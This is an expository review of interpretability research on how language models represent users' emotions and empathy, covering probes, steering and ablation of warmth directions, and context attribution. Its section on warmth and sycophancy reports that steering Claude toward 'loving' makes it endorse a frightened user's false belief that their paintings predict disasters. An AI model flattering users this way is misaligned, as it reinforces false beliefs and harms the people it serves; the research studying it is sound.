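Users also mention emotions they don't feel, and a program that searched for emotion words would count "I'm not feeling sad" as sadness. In Claude's early layers, the reading at the emotion word was similar whether the user claimed the feeling or denied it. By the late layers, the reading had dropped to nearly zero for the denied feeling but stayed high for the claimed one. At the colon, the readings for the two messages differed only in the later layers.

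Messages also often involve several people. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 messages in which two people feel different emotions, each followed by a sentence that refers back to both. When the text referred back to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers, and the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. A model must at least track who feels what to avoid treating a sister's grief as the user's own.

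The model also represents the user's emotion separately from the emotion of its own reply. The researchers had a model write dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different emotions, then built separate vectors for the emotions of the speaker and of the other party. The two sets were nearly at right angles. The vectors from the stories resemble the speaker's set more closely, so a reading at the colon mostly reflects the tone of the coming reply. Even when the "sad" reading there is low, the model may still represent the user's sadness along a different direction.

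These vectors become active where an emotion is relevant to the words being processed or about to come, and fade elsewhere, so none of them holds a lasting record of anyone's mood. The researchers tried to train a probe to identify a character's emotion at every point, including when the character was hiding it. The probe did well on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but its strongest matches in ordinary documents had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected overfitting.

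Ten turns after the user mentions having had the dog put down, a model can still retrieve that fact from the transcript when it becomes relevant, even if it hasn't kept a representation of guilt active in the meantime. However, it isn't guaranteed to do so.

### "Loving" before every reply

In most of the twelve early messages, the user's emotion and a suitable reply have a similar tone. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight more in which the two should differ, each ending with "What do you think?" The users in these messages:

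- are nervous about AI
- have lost their job after fifteen years
- complain that the last response was useless
- have put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency
- are ignoring chest pains
- plan to drive through the night without having slept
- have a boring sales report to write
- have just learned that honey never spoils.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared readings at the full stop before the final question and at the colon. Activation of the "loving" vector rose substantially between the two in all eight cases, even the one about honey. All twelve earlier messages had also activated it. In a separate example, a user wrote that everything was terrible, and the vector was active both before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. The researchers interpret the rise as preparation for a caring response regardless of what the user expresses.

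If so, part of Claude's warmth doesn't depend on the details of the message, or even on whether the user is unhappy. But this comparison has a weakness that the Tylenol test doesn't. It compares the reading at a full stop with the reading at a colon, and different kinds of tokens can have different typical readings for reasons unrelated to care.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) shows how much the choice of token can matter. Hollowell rebuilt the 171 vectors in Gemma 2 27B and searched 47,274 documents for the token at which each vector was most active. For 52.6% of the vectors, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, which suggests that this pattern is partly a general feature of extreme activations. The emotion's own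 word appeared in 148 of the most strongly activating documents, but the vector peaked on it in only nine of them. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, so the vectors did respond to emotional text.

As controls, researchers could measure "loving" at the same colon after requests to sort a list or convert a currency. If it were just as high there, the rise would be weak evidence of care for the user. They could also check whether it rises at the start of any speaker's turn, including a rude character's.

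The warmth also varies within the reply. One user in the study's test transcripts sent a confused message full of misused technical terms. The "loving" vector was below its baseline for most of Claude's businesslike reasoning about what to do, and rose only at the end, where Claude planned to be patient and helpful. Another user believed that a dead grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The vector was most active where Claude acknowledged the comfort this belief gave, and less active where it gently disagreed. Artificially strengthening the vector makes Claude more sycophantic, so a high reading isn't necessarily good for the user.

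### How a constant signal and a changing one fit together

These results don't conflict, because the two kinds of test measure different things. Let *h*(*m*) be the model's activity at the colon after message *m*. It can always be split into two parts:

*h*(*m*) = *c* + *d*(*m*).

Here *c* is the average over many messages, and *d*(*m*) is how message *m* differs from that average. When researchers compare two messages at the same colon, *c* cancels out, leaving *d*(*m*₁) − *d*(*m*₂). The Tylenol and anniversary experiments therefore reveal the part that changes between messages, but couldn't detect a constant part of any size. The "loving" vector's activity after every message suggests a contribution from *c*. A model can have a constant readiness to be kind as well as signals for alarm, pride or sorrow that depend on what the user wrote.

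For example, suppose "loving" has an invented reading of 5 after both Tylenol messages, while "terrified" has a reading of 1 after the safe dose and 4 after the dangerous one. The two replies could begin with the same friendly words, with only the reply about the dangerous dose going on to urge the user to get medical help. That would resemble the templated replies that Gueorguieva and colleagues describe, in which the moves stay the same and at least some of the content varies. But nobody has shown that the two kinds of signal correspond to those two parts of a reply.

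Training seems to add to the constant part. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude with its base model, the version before it was trained as an assistant. Training raised the activation of vectors such as "reflective", "gloomy" and "vulnerable", and lowered that of "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger for the charged ones.

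The warmth may predate this training. One test message came from a user who said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI really listened. The representations of "loving" and "empathetic" were highly active in both the base model and the finished model. Training shifted the other emotions away from "elated" and towards "weary". The base model wrote that it was honoured by the user's trust before expressing concern, while the finished model expressed concern directly from the start. This is only one message, but the finished model's better reply doesn't seem to have come from a stronger "loving" representation.

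### What the colon predicts about the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the signal before the reply carries over into it. For the same eight messages, they had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each response and averaged the probe readings over them. These averages had a correlation of 0.87 with readings at the colon and 0.59 with readings at the user's full stop, so the colon readings predict about 76% of the variation and the full-stop readings about 35%. The colon readings therefore seem to capture the tone Claude is about to adopt, not just the user's tone.

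This comparison is limited because it represents the user's message with a single token near the end. An average over all the user's words might have predicted the reply better.

The constant part can also inflate the correlation. If "loving" is always high and "hostile" always low, both at the colon and in the reply, then pooling many emotions will produce a high correlation even if nothing specific to the message carries over. Subtracting each emotion's average over the eight messages before calculating the correlation would remove this effect, but with so few messages the result would be rather uncertain.

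Finally, 20 tokens cover little more than the opening of a reply. To the user who had lost their job, Claude began, "That's a rough situation, especially after 15 years." The reply mentions the 15 years, a telling detail, but the sample stops just before the advice starts. So the model's representation at the colon predicts the tone of the first sentence or two, but it is not known whether it predicts any adjustment in the help that follows.

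### Broad emotions and fine circumstances

The 171 vectors overlap a great deal, so they distinguish fewer shades of feeling than their number may suggest. In Hollowell's test, "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of the 20 passages that activated them most. The top 20 passages for each of 16 fear vectors made 320 entries in total, but these contained only 72 different peaks. Hollowell describes the group as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector" when most active.

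The overlap affects empathy in particular. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 (an angle of about 19 degrees) between their warmth-versus-coldness vector and their empathy-versus-indifference vector. Differences between samples of stories can't explain this gap, so the two vectors are distinct. But a probe for "empathy" would still mostly measure warmth, which is also the main problem with the classifiers that score finished replies.

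Emotion vectors wouldn't capture everything in a message even if they were perfectly distinct. The list includes "guilty", "relieved", "lonely" and "grief-stricken", so the probes might separate an owner who had the dog put down from one whose dog died in its sleep. Testing such pairs would be easy and more relevant to consolation than testing prompts about painkillers. But no vector represents having to tell a six-year-old after school that the dog has died, or the fact that the dog once belonged to the user's late wife. The model may well represent those facts along directions that nobody has looked for, so identical readings on all 171 vectors wouldn't prove that it had ignored them.

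### Whether other models have the same vectors

Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on the same model, but several have rebuilt the emotion vectors in open models. Most tested whether the main differences between the vectors match people's ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) did this in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The table shows the correlations with human ratings.

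| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base model (Hollowell) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (van der Ben and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The figures for the two smaller models are biased upward because they are the highest from any layer and either of two sets of stories. Even so, valence clearly replicates, but the evidence for arousal is weaker. For arousal, van der Ben and colleagues got correlations of at most 0.21 in both models when Apertus had written the stories, and about twice that when Gemma had. Hollowell matched Claude's arousal figure, but only in late layers and with all 171 emotions, and so doesn't count arousal as replicated. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that emotion representations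 are arranged by valence and arousal in three other open models.

These findings provide little evidence about whether a model's empathy tracks what the user said. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in the model's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer has processed the context. That correlation could reflect the meanings of individual words alone. Sofroniew and colleagues call their results on this point unsurprising and treat them as a sanity check.

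Where emotions appear in the layers also varies between models. In Apertus-8B, valence emerged abruptly about halfway through, roughly as the results for Claude would suggest. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaked before the middle and then faded, so a researcher who followed the rule of reading two-thirds of the way through could miss it. The method may need other changes for small models, since *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that the version used on frontier models doesn't transfer to them directly.

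Hong's reproduction is more useful for judging whether empathy tracks what the user said, because it repeats the tests on users' messages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the intended emotion ranked first among twelve in 9 of the 12 scenarios and second or third in the other three, for an average rank of 1.33. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore has much the same coarse sensitivity to implied feelings as Claude.

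Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, objects that the work on Claude doesn't rule out the possibility that the model is only detecting the topic. This seems too harsh, since the Tylenol and anniversary messages keep the topic fixed. But Venkatesh's own test adds evidence from three small open models, using 100 trios of messages. In one trio, the user has been accepted to a PhD programme in the first message, has been rejected in the second, and has received an email about it in the third, which is neutral. Venkatesh measured whether the model's next word was more likely to be one like "congratulations" or a flatter one like "noted" or "sorry".

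In 69% to 85% of the trios, depending on the model, good news shifted this balance upwards and bad news shifted it downwards. Venkatesh compares these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is too high. Two random shifts would both go in the right direction only 25% of the time, and a model that responded only to the topic would shift both balances the same way. The result is therefore stronger than Venkatesh's comparison suggests. The models could still be reacting to the single word "rejected", though. The Tylenol test deals with this problem better because it changes only one digit.

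The rise in "loving" before a reply is harder to generalize to other models. Hollowell's base model has no assistant turn, and a correlation with human ratings of valence doesn't show what happens inside a model before it replies. So far, the evidence for a constant warm component comes essentially from one model and about twenty messages.

### Information that is present but may go unused

A probe can show that a signal is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, November 2026) provides an unusually clear example. The researchers extracted directions for eight emotions, including joy, sadness and fear, from two small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to judge whether tweets were positive or negative, using only the strength of those eight directions. It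 was right 88.7% of the time for the smaller model and 90.7% for the larger one, so the directions contained information about sentiment.

To test whether the models relied on it, Khan and colleagues removed the emotion directions and had the models classify tweets themselves. Accuracy fell by more than 9 percentage points, from about 87% to 78%. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point, but it also disturbed the models' activity far less. When the researchers removed only enough of the emotion directions to match that disturbance, accuracy fell 2.4 points more than with random directions in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the extra drop was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

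The models therefore seem to use these directions somewhat, more for tweets than for reviews, but much less than one might expect from the classifier's accuracy. The matched test is hard to pass because it leaves most of the emotional signal in place. But the directions overlap heavily with a general distinction between positive and negative text, so even the losses may not be due to emotion itself. Sorting tweets is also very different from comforting someone, and these models are much smaller than Claude.

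The same question applies to the Tylenol result. Claude's "terrified" vector responds to the dose, and adding emotion vectors to Claude's internal activity can change what it does in other settings. Hong's attempt to repeat one of those experiments in Llama gives some reason for caution. Adding a positive emotion while the model considered an activity made Claude prefer that activity more, but in Llama the effect was small and in the opposite direction, even though the probes had behaved much as they do in Claude. To show that Claude uses the signal here, researchers would have to remove the "terrified" component after the 8,000 mg message and see whether the reply still expressed alarm.

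## Steering and removing empathy directions inside models

Researchers can test whether a model's replies depend on a direction by adding it while the model writes (steering) or removing it (ablation). Several studies have made replies warmer or colder this way, but a reply can become warmer without fitting the user's message any better.

### How to add and remove a direction

Jisun and Ha and colleagues both build their directions from replies that people have scored on the EPITOME scales. If *μ*⁺ is the model's average activity for high-scoring replies and *μ*⁻ is the average for low-scoring ones, the direction is

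*v* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻.

To steer, they add a multiple of *v* to the model's activity *h* while it writes:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative *α* pushes the other way. To ablate, Jisun first scales the direction to a length of 1, giving *u* = *v*/‖*v*‖. The product *h* · *u* then measures how far the activity extends along the direction, and subtracting that much of *u* leaves nothing along it:

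*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*.

Real models use thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. Suppose the activity averages (5, 4) for warm replies and (2, 0) for cold ones. Then *v* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and *u* is (0.6, 0.8). If the model's current activity is (2, 1), its warmth reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Adding *v* once gives (5, 5), with a reading of 7. Ablation instead gives (0.8, −0.6), with a reading of 0.

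Any large enough push will change what a model writes, so these experiments also need random directions of the same size for comparison.

### Changing the tone

Early results were modest. In *Conversations*, Chebrolu, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) steered Llama 3.1-8B towards emotional support in text-message chats. The average score for joyful words rose from 0.125 to 0.135, and the model used more first-person pronouns.

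Readers can notice stronger steering. For *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Moderate steering reliably strengthened the intended emotion while keeping the text comprehensible. The effect was large for disgust and fear but very small for surprise. The researchers define style as "content-agnostic", meaning how something is said rather than what is said, so this experiment can show that readers perceive more sadness or joy, but not that the emotion suits the user's message.

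Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered an early layer at only the last 15 tokens, where their tests suggested that empathy originated. Raters then scored how well each reply fitted the conversation, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.38 with this steering, 2.42 without steering and 2.47 with steering at every layer and token. Each average comes from only 10 to 46 replies. The unsteered model also scored poorly on everything else, so some of the improvement may have come from writing more coherent text messages.

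Some of the steered replies were warm but absurd. When one person said they were sledding with their roommates, the model answered, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." The paper concludes that a fixed vector can push a model toward a behaviour but can't make that behaviour appropriate.

### Adding and removing warmth and understanding

Jisun tried both steering and ablation, with separate directions for affective empathy (EPITOME's emotional reactions) and cognitive empathy (EPITOME's interpretations). The steering experiments used 50 prompts, 40 of them from people seeking emotional support. The table shows how much adding the affective direction raised the classifier's affective score, which runs from 0 to 2. For comparison, it also shows how much higher each model normally scores on emotional prompts than on neutral ones.

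| Model | Rise from steering | Normal gap between emotional and neutral prompts | Rise as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

The gap serves only as a point of comparison here. Nearly all of the steering effect came from the emotional prompts, where the replies were already fairly warm, so steering didn't turn neutral replies into sympathetic ones. The effect of the same steering therefore depended on the message, but this shows only a broad sensitivity to whether the user needs support.

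Qwen's result is the most convincing. The rise was larger than with any of 12 random directions of the same size, and GPT-4o also rated the replies warmer as Jisun moved from strong negative to strong positive steering, though a second judge model did not. Llama's rise appeared at only one of the two layers tested, the one where differences in surface wording were more likely to have influenced the direction. All three results depend on a classifier that learned from the same kind of labels as the direction, so it may be giving higher scores for emotional vocabulary.

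Adding the cognitive direction produced no change that the classifier could measure in any model. The classifier is poor at detecting differences in understanding between equally warm replies, so this doesn't show that the steering failed. The wording of the replies changed considerably, but random directions of the same size changed it about as much.

Jisun ablated a direction by removing it from every layer and every token. This had no clear effect on either kind of empathy in Qwen or Llama, but with 15 prompts, the test could detect only drops of about one point or more on a seven-point scale.

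Gemma was the exception. Removing its cognitive direction lowered the classifier's cognitive score to 0.11, compared with 0.31 when Jisun removed random directions, while the affective score stayed near its maximum. The drop in the cognitive score was about as large as the normal difference between Gemma's replies to emotional and neutral prompts, which the classifier can detect.

The replies also became shorter, falling from about 100 words to 66. Adjusting for length shrank the drop in GPT-4o's cognitive rating from 0.40 to 0.13, which was no longer significant. The drop in the classifier's score barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.19, so length alone can't explain it. Gemma's replies seem to have become more like the stock reply to the dog's owner, with as much warmth but fewer signs of understanding. But the generic "This must be terrifying" gets the top score for interpretation, so the lower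 score doesn't show that Gemma's replies became less specific to each user.

Oddly, removing the direction had an effect but adding it had none. The direction may be necessary but not sufficient for Gemma to express understanding. The classifier could also have missed a small improvement from adding the direction.

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, found a similar gap between detecting empathy and controlling it. In the paper's scenarios, a model has a task, such as collecting coins, and meets someone who needs help. Probes distinguished empathic from task-focused text almost perfectly, but steering had the intended effect only 65.3% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7% in Phi-3-mini. In a scenario about suicide, steering worked half the time in both models.

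Cadile's probe may not have measured empathy. In Phi-3-mini, even the most empathic text had negative readings, just less negative than the rest. Cadile suggests the probe measured a lack of focus on the task, and a model could focus less on the coins without getting better at understanding the person.

### Do warmth and understanding compete?

Ha and colleagues built directions for all three EPITOME scales in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and added each at layer 15 while the models replied to 200 posts. Each direction raised the score on its own scale in every model, but often changed the scores on the other scales too. The table shows the cosines between directions and some of the changes in score when *α* was 1.

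| | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, emotional reactions and interpretations | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Cosine, emotional reactions and explorations | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| **Adding emotional reactions** | | | |
| Change in emotional reactions | +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Change in interpretations | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| **Adding explorations** | | | |
| Change in explorations | +0.57 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
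| Change in emotional reactions | −0.23 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The directions for emotional reactions and interpretations are between 104 and 109 degrees apart, slightly more than a right angle, so adding one unit of the interpretations direction also subtracts about 0.3 units along the emotional reactions direction. Adding the interpretations direction lowered emotional reactions in Llama and Qwen, but raised them slightly in Mistral.

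Much of the opposition between warmth and understanding seems to come from the examples that Ha and colleagues used to build the directions, rather than from competition between the two inside the model. If the warm replies in their sample contained fewer interpretations than the cold ones, subtracting the cold average from the warm one would give a direction that adds warmth and removes interpretation, even if the model represents the two independently.

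Ha and colleagues tested this in Llama by matching the high-scoring and low-scoring samples on the other two scales. Matching moved the cosine between the two directions from −0.395 to −0.124, so about two-thirds of the opposition disappeared. Each direction still raised its own score. This was one run on one model, and the paper gives no margin of error for the cosines, so it is unclear whether any real opposition remains.

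Jisun also found that adding warmth lowered the interpretations score, by 0.22 in Llama and 0.12 in Qwen. This is weak evidence that warmth and interpretation really compete, because Jisun's directions came from the same EPITOME dataset, apparently without such matching. Qwen's figure is especially doubtful, since the classifier's interpretations scores didn't distinguish its replies to emotional prompts from its replies to neutral ones.

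Some of the other trade-offs may occur because different kinds of empathy compete for space in the reply. The directions for emotional reactions and explorations are nearly at right angles, yet adding the explorations direction lowered emotional reactions in all three models. Ha and colleagues suggest that questions replace sympathetic words. Matching the samples reduced the drop in emotional reactions in Llama from 0.12 to 0.05, so the examples were again part of the cause.

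Running out of space can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test without steering, Ha and colleagues told the models to reflect the person's situation, show understanding and ask one question. Qwen's replies shrank from about 127 tokens to 69, and its emotional reactions score fell from 1.37 to 0.90. Qwen had room for more sympathy but ended its replies early, perhaps because a question is a natural place to end a turn. The trade-off is avoidable, since Llama asked far more questions under the same instruction and its emotional reactions score rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.02.

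Warmth and understanding are probably not opposed, because one sentence can express both. "Fourteen years, and he was still here yesterday" is warm largely because it shows an understanding of what the owner has lost.

### A higher score for understanding

A reply can score higher on interpretations without becoming more specific. In an example from Ha and colleagues, someone writes that they lay down on the grass on their way home, enjoyed it, and want to remind others to get away from their electronics. Mistral's reply when steered towards interpretations agreed that people often forget to enjoy nature, included advice to sit under a tree or lie on the grass, and thanked the writer for sharing. The classifier gave this reply 2, the maximum, and the unsteered reply 0. But the steered reply mentions the grass only as general advice, and would suit almost any post praising the outdoors.

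When GPT-5-mini scored the same replies with the same rubric, its scores showed little improvement. With *α* at 1, its interpretations scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.09, while the classifier's rose by 0.16 to 0.35. GPT-5-mini had already given the unsteered replies at least 1.75 out of 2, which left little room for improvement. Whether or not this explains the small changes, the evidence that this direction adds understanding is much weaker than the evidence that the other direction adds warmth.

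### Warmth and sycophancy

More warmth can make a reply fit the user's situation less well. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors and measured its sycophancy and needless harshness. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting it made Claude less sycophantic but harsher.

In one test, a user said they had painted a flood six months before it happened and a person before meeting them. They believed their paintings predicted the future and were now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude acknowledged the fear but politely disagreed with the belief. It asked how many paintings had not come true and suggested painting something specific and dated, then waiting to see what happened.

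The researchers then added the "loving" vector at a strength of 0.1, a tenth of the typical size of the model's activity at that layer. Claude now called the paintings a gift and suggested adding scenes of joy and healing. When the researchers subtracted the same amount, Claude disagreed more bluntly and no longer acknowledged the fear.

The loving reply still mentions the paintings, the disasters and the fear, but its appraisal is much worse. The user is frightened because they believe the paintings come true, and in that reply Claude encouraged the belief. The unsteered reply is less affectionate, but it gives the user a reason to be less afraid.

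Sycophancy and warmth also overlap in open models. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, worked mainly with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85.0% to 46.0% and warmth from 61.5% to 26.5%. When the researchers tried to raise warmth at the same time, it reached only 30.0% with ordinary steering, but 42.0% when they first transformed the model's activity so that each trait had its own independent coordinate. Sycophancy was 51.5% with both methods. The two traits are therefore partly separable, though warmth remained well below its starting point.

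Adding warmth alone hardly changed sycophancy in this model (84.5%), unlike in Claude. Sycophancy was already so high that it may have had little room to rise.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* describes other work on open models in which steering emotional intensity changed both refusals and sycophancy. A possible explanation from that work is that steering simply makes words typical of refusals more or less likely, since those words tend to be negative and low in intensity. If something similar happens with "loving", that vector might make words of disagreement less likely whatever the user believes.

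### Why steering says little about tracking

These experiments show that researchers can change how warm the replies of at least some models are. They don't show whether that warmth normally depends on what the user said, because steering adds the same vector regardless of the message.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose one message produces the activity (2, 1) and another, with one detail changed, produces (4, 2). Adding *v* turns these into (5, 5) and (7, 6), which raises both warmth readings by 5. The difference between the two messages is still (2, 1), because steering has changed only the constant part of the activity. Later layers may respond differently to the two results, as Jisun's emotional and neutral prompts suggest, but the experiment isn't designed to test which details matter.

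Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, changed a model's warmth on a schedule unrelated to the user. While Qwen3.5-4B played a friend who texts, they steered a single neuron towards warmth or distance, changing the direction between messages. A judge model rated how distant each reply was on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 3.38 when the schedule called for a cool reply and 1.55 when it called for a warm one. Two other judges gave similar ratings. A user might wrongly attribute the sudden coolness to what they had just written. The message still mattered somewhat, since the model greeted news of a new job with "OMG that's insane" even when steered towards distance.

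Steering can also adapt to the situation. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that adaptive steering raised the emotional richness of replies in mental health consultations by about 19% in two small models. But a judge model scored the replies on richness, completeness and professionalism, and none of these measures whether the emotion suited the particular person.

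A small change to the method would make it more useful for studying tracking. Instead of pushing the activity by a fixed amount, Ogasawara and colleagues can set its reading along a direction to a chosen value *t*:

*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *h* · *u*)*u*.

This design is meant to make the strength of steering easier to interpret, but it also removes differences between messages. In the example, the two messages have warmth readings of 2 and 4. Setting *t* to 3 changes their activity to (2.6, 1.8) and (3.4, 1.2), which both have a reading of 3. The model keeps an ordinary amount of warmth, but the amount no longer depends on the message. Ablation would also make the readings equal, but it would set both to zero, which might make every reply cold.

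Researchers could hold the activation along an empathy direction at the same value while the model responds to two messages that differ in one detail, such as whether the user's dog died this morning or last spring. If the model normally expresses more urgent concern about the recent death, but equal concern when the value is fixed, the difference must have depended on that direction. None of these studies ran this test.

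If the difference remained, the model might still be using the detail through other directions. Ha and colleagues found that telling a model to be a cynical person lowered its emotional reactions score by up to 0.74 but barely moved its activity along the direction for emotional reactions. So a model can become much colder with little change along that direction, and its concern for a particular user might also depend largely on other directions.

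## Tracing expressed concern back to the user's words

Steering and ablation start from a direction inside the model, but researchers can also start from a sentence of concern in the reply and trace it back to the user's words it depends on. They can delete words from the message, block the model's access to them, or copy internal activity between two messages that differ in one detail. No published study seems to have deleted or blocked a user's words and measured the effect on an empathic reply. Two groups have copied activity between emotional messages, but they scored only one word of the reply.

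### Deleting a sentence

Suppose a user writes, "I've been off work with my back since March. Today I got an eviction notice. I don't know how to tell the kids." The chatbot replies, "That sounds really hard. An eviction notice doesn't usually mean you have to leave at once, so ask a housing adviser about your rights before you tell the kids."

*Context attribution* means finding the parts of a model's input that led it to write a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the problem for answers based on documents. The simplest method is to delete one sentence of the input, leave the reply as it was, and calculate how much less likely the model would have been to write it. Let *m* be the user's message, *y* the reply so far, and *r* the next part of the reply, with tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₜ. The log-probability of *r* is the sum over its tokens:

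log *P*(*r* | *m*, *y*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*r*ᵢ | *m*, *y*, *r*₁ … *r*ᵢ₋₁).

If *m*∖*s* is the message without sentence *s*, the effect of *s* on *r* is the drop

log *P*(*r* | *m*, *y*) − log *P*(*r* | *m*∖*s*, *y*).

A drop of 1 makes the words about 2.7 times less likely. The table shows invented results for deleting the sentence about the eviction notice.

| Part of the reply | Full message | Sentence deleted | Drop |
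|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds really hard." | −2.1 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| "An eviction notice" | −4.0 | −15.0 | 11.0 |
| "doesn't usually mean you have to leave at once," | −9.0 | −9.5 | 0.5 |
| "so ask a housing adviser about your rights before you tell the kids." | −11.0 | −11.8 | 0.8 |

The log-probability of "That sounds really hard" barely changes, because the model would say it to anyone with a bad back and a worry about their children. The second sentence's log-probability drops by 12.3 in total, making it about 220,000 times less likely. Three words that only repeat what the user said account for 11 of the 12.3, so the drop is not strong evidence that the advice depends on the eviction.

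### Copying

A model can repeat a user's words through a fairly simple mechanism. Its *attention heads* move information between tokens, each drawing more from some earlier tokens than others. Some heads specialise in copying. If a text contains the words A B and A appears again, these heads make B more likely. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tests how much copying heads rely on the first A by replacing it with another word. The heads kept only 7% to 26% of their contribution to B. So if a user mentions an "eviction notice" and the reply contains "eviction", a copying head can supply "notice" even if nothing else in the model uses the meaning of "eviction".

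The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues describe mixes paraphrases with advice, so copied details can appear in the middle of stock advice as well as in the opening. For example, "An eviction notice is a lot to deal with, so be gentle with yourself tonight" would show the same sharp drop on its first three words.

The test should therefore score the appraisal and the advice but not the repeated words. However, dropping those words from the sum isn't enough. In the table, the rest of the second sentence falls by only 1.3, but this may be because "An eviction notice" is still in the reply and the model can predict the advice from those words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with the statements "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Deleting the source of the birth year may hardly affect the second statement, because the first already supplies the year.

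*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that, in answers to 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words got 29% of the credit for the next word and the question got 25%. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to conclude from such a result that the prompt didn't matter. To avoid this, Nguyen recommends stating exactly what a score explains, what stays fixed and which words can receive credit.

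For an empathic reply, the simplest remedy is to remove the repeated words before scoring it. The advice becomes "You don't usually have to leave at once, so ask a housing adviser about your rights before you tell the kids." If its score still dropped by, say, 9 when the eviction sentence was deleted, the advice itself would depend on the eviction. The stock reply becomes "This is a lot to deal with, so be gentle with yourself tonight," and its score might drop by only 0.3, which would mean that the original reply's link to the eviction was only copying. Where possible, researchers should use replies that the model wrote without the repetition, since it may never produce the edited sentences.

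Other methods trace influence through the model's own text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph of how the prompt affects each part of the output, both directly and through earlier parts. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes FlashTrace, a similar method that passes the credit given to generated words back to whatever influenced them. In long conversations, the chatbot's earlier turns also include information from what the user said. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that tracing back through those turns step by step worked better than a single pass in all four sets of replayed conversations. This kind of tracing would suit long emotional conversations, because a chatbot that mentions the eviction ten turns later may be drawing on its own earlier sympathetic replies.

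### When a small drop misleads

Suppose the user had added, "We have to be out by the 30th." Deleting only this sentence or only the one about the notice might barely change the housing advice, because the other still indicates the eviction. Deleting both would show that the advice depends on the eviction.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend deleting random subsets of the input and fitting a linear model that gives each sentence one score. They expect this method to struggle when several sentences carry the same information, so it could miss such overlap in a user's message. They found that 32 random deletions were usually enough, even for long documents. A five-sentence message has only 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so researchers could test them all and see which sentences can stand in for each other.

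Long chat histories are harder to trace because deleting each piece in turn takes one model run per piece. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm whose number of runs depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the input, provided that the effects of removing text are sufficiently well behaved. They also warn that faster methods without such guarantees can fail when pieces of the input interact.

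A drop can also be small because the model would have written the sentence anyway. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four attribution methods on models before and after training them on some of the passages later used as context. The passage rankings from before and after training agreed only moderately (0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The methods correctly identified which passages the model had already learned from at most 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

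This is a serious problem for someone checking a citation, because a passage can fully support an answer and still score near zero. It matters less for testing whether a response tracks what the user said. If a model would refer anyone with a bad back and children to a housing adviser, its advice doesn't depend on the eviction notice, even if it fits the user's situation well.

Trinh and colleagues also distinguish between a necessary passage, without which the answer fails, and a sufficient one, which preserves the answer on its own. Testing for sufficiency helps when several passages carry the same information. If the housing advice stays likely when only the eviction sentence is left, that sentence is enough to produce the advice, even if deleting it from the full message had little effect.

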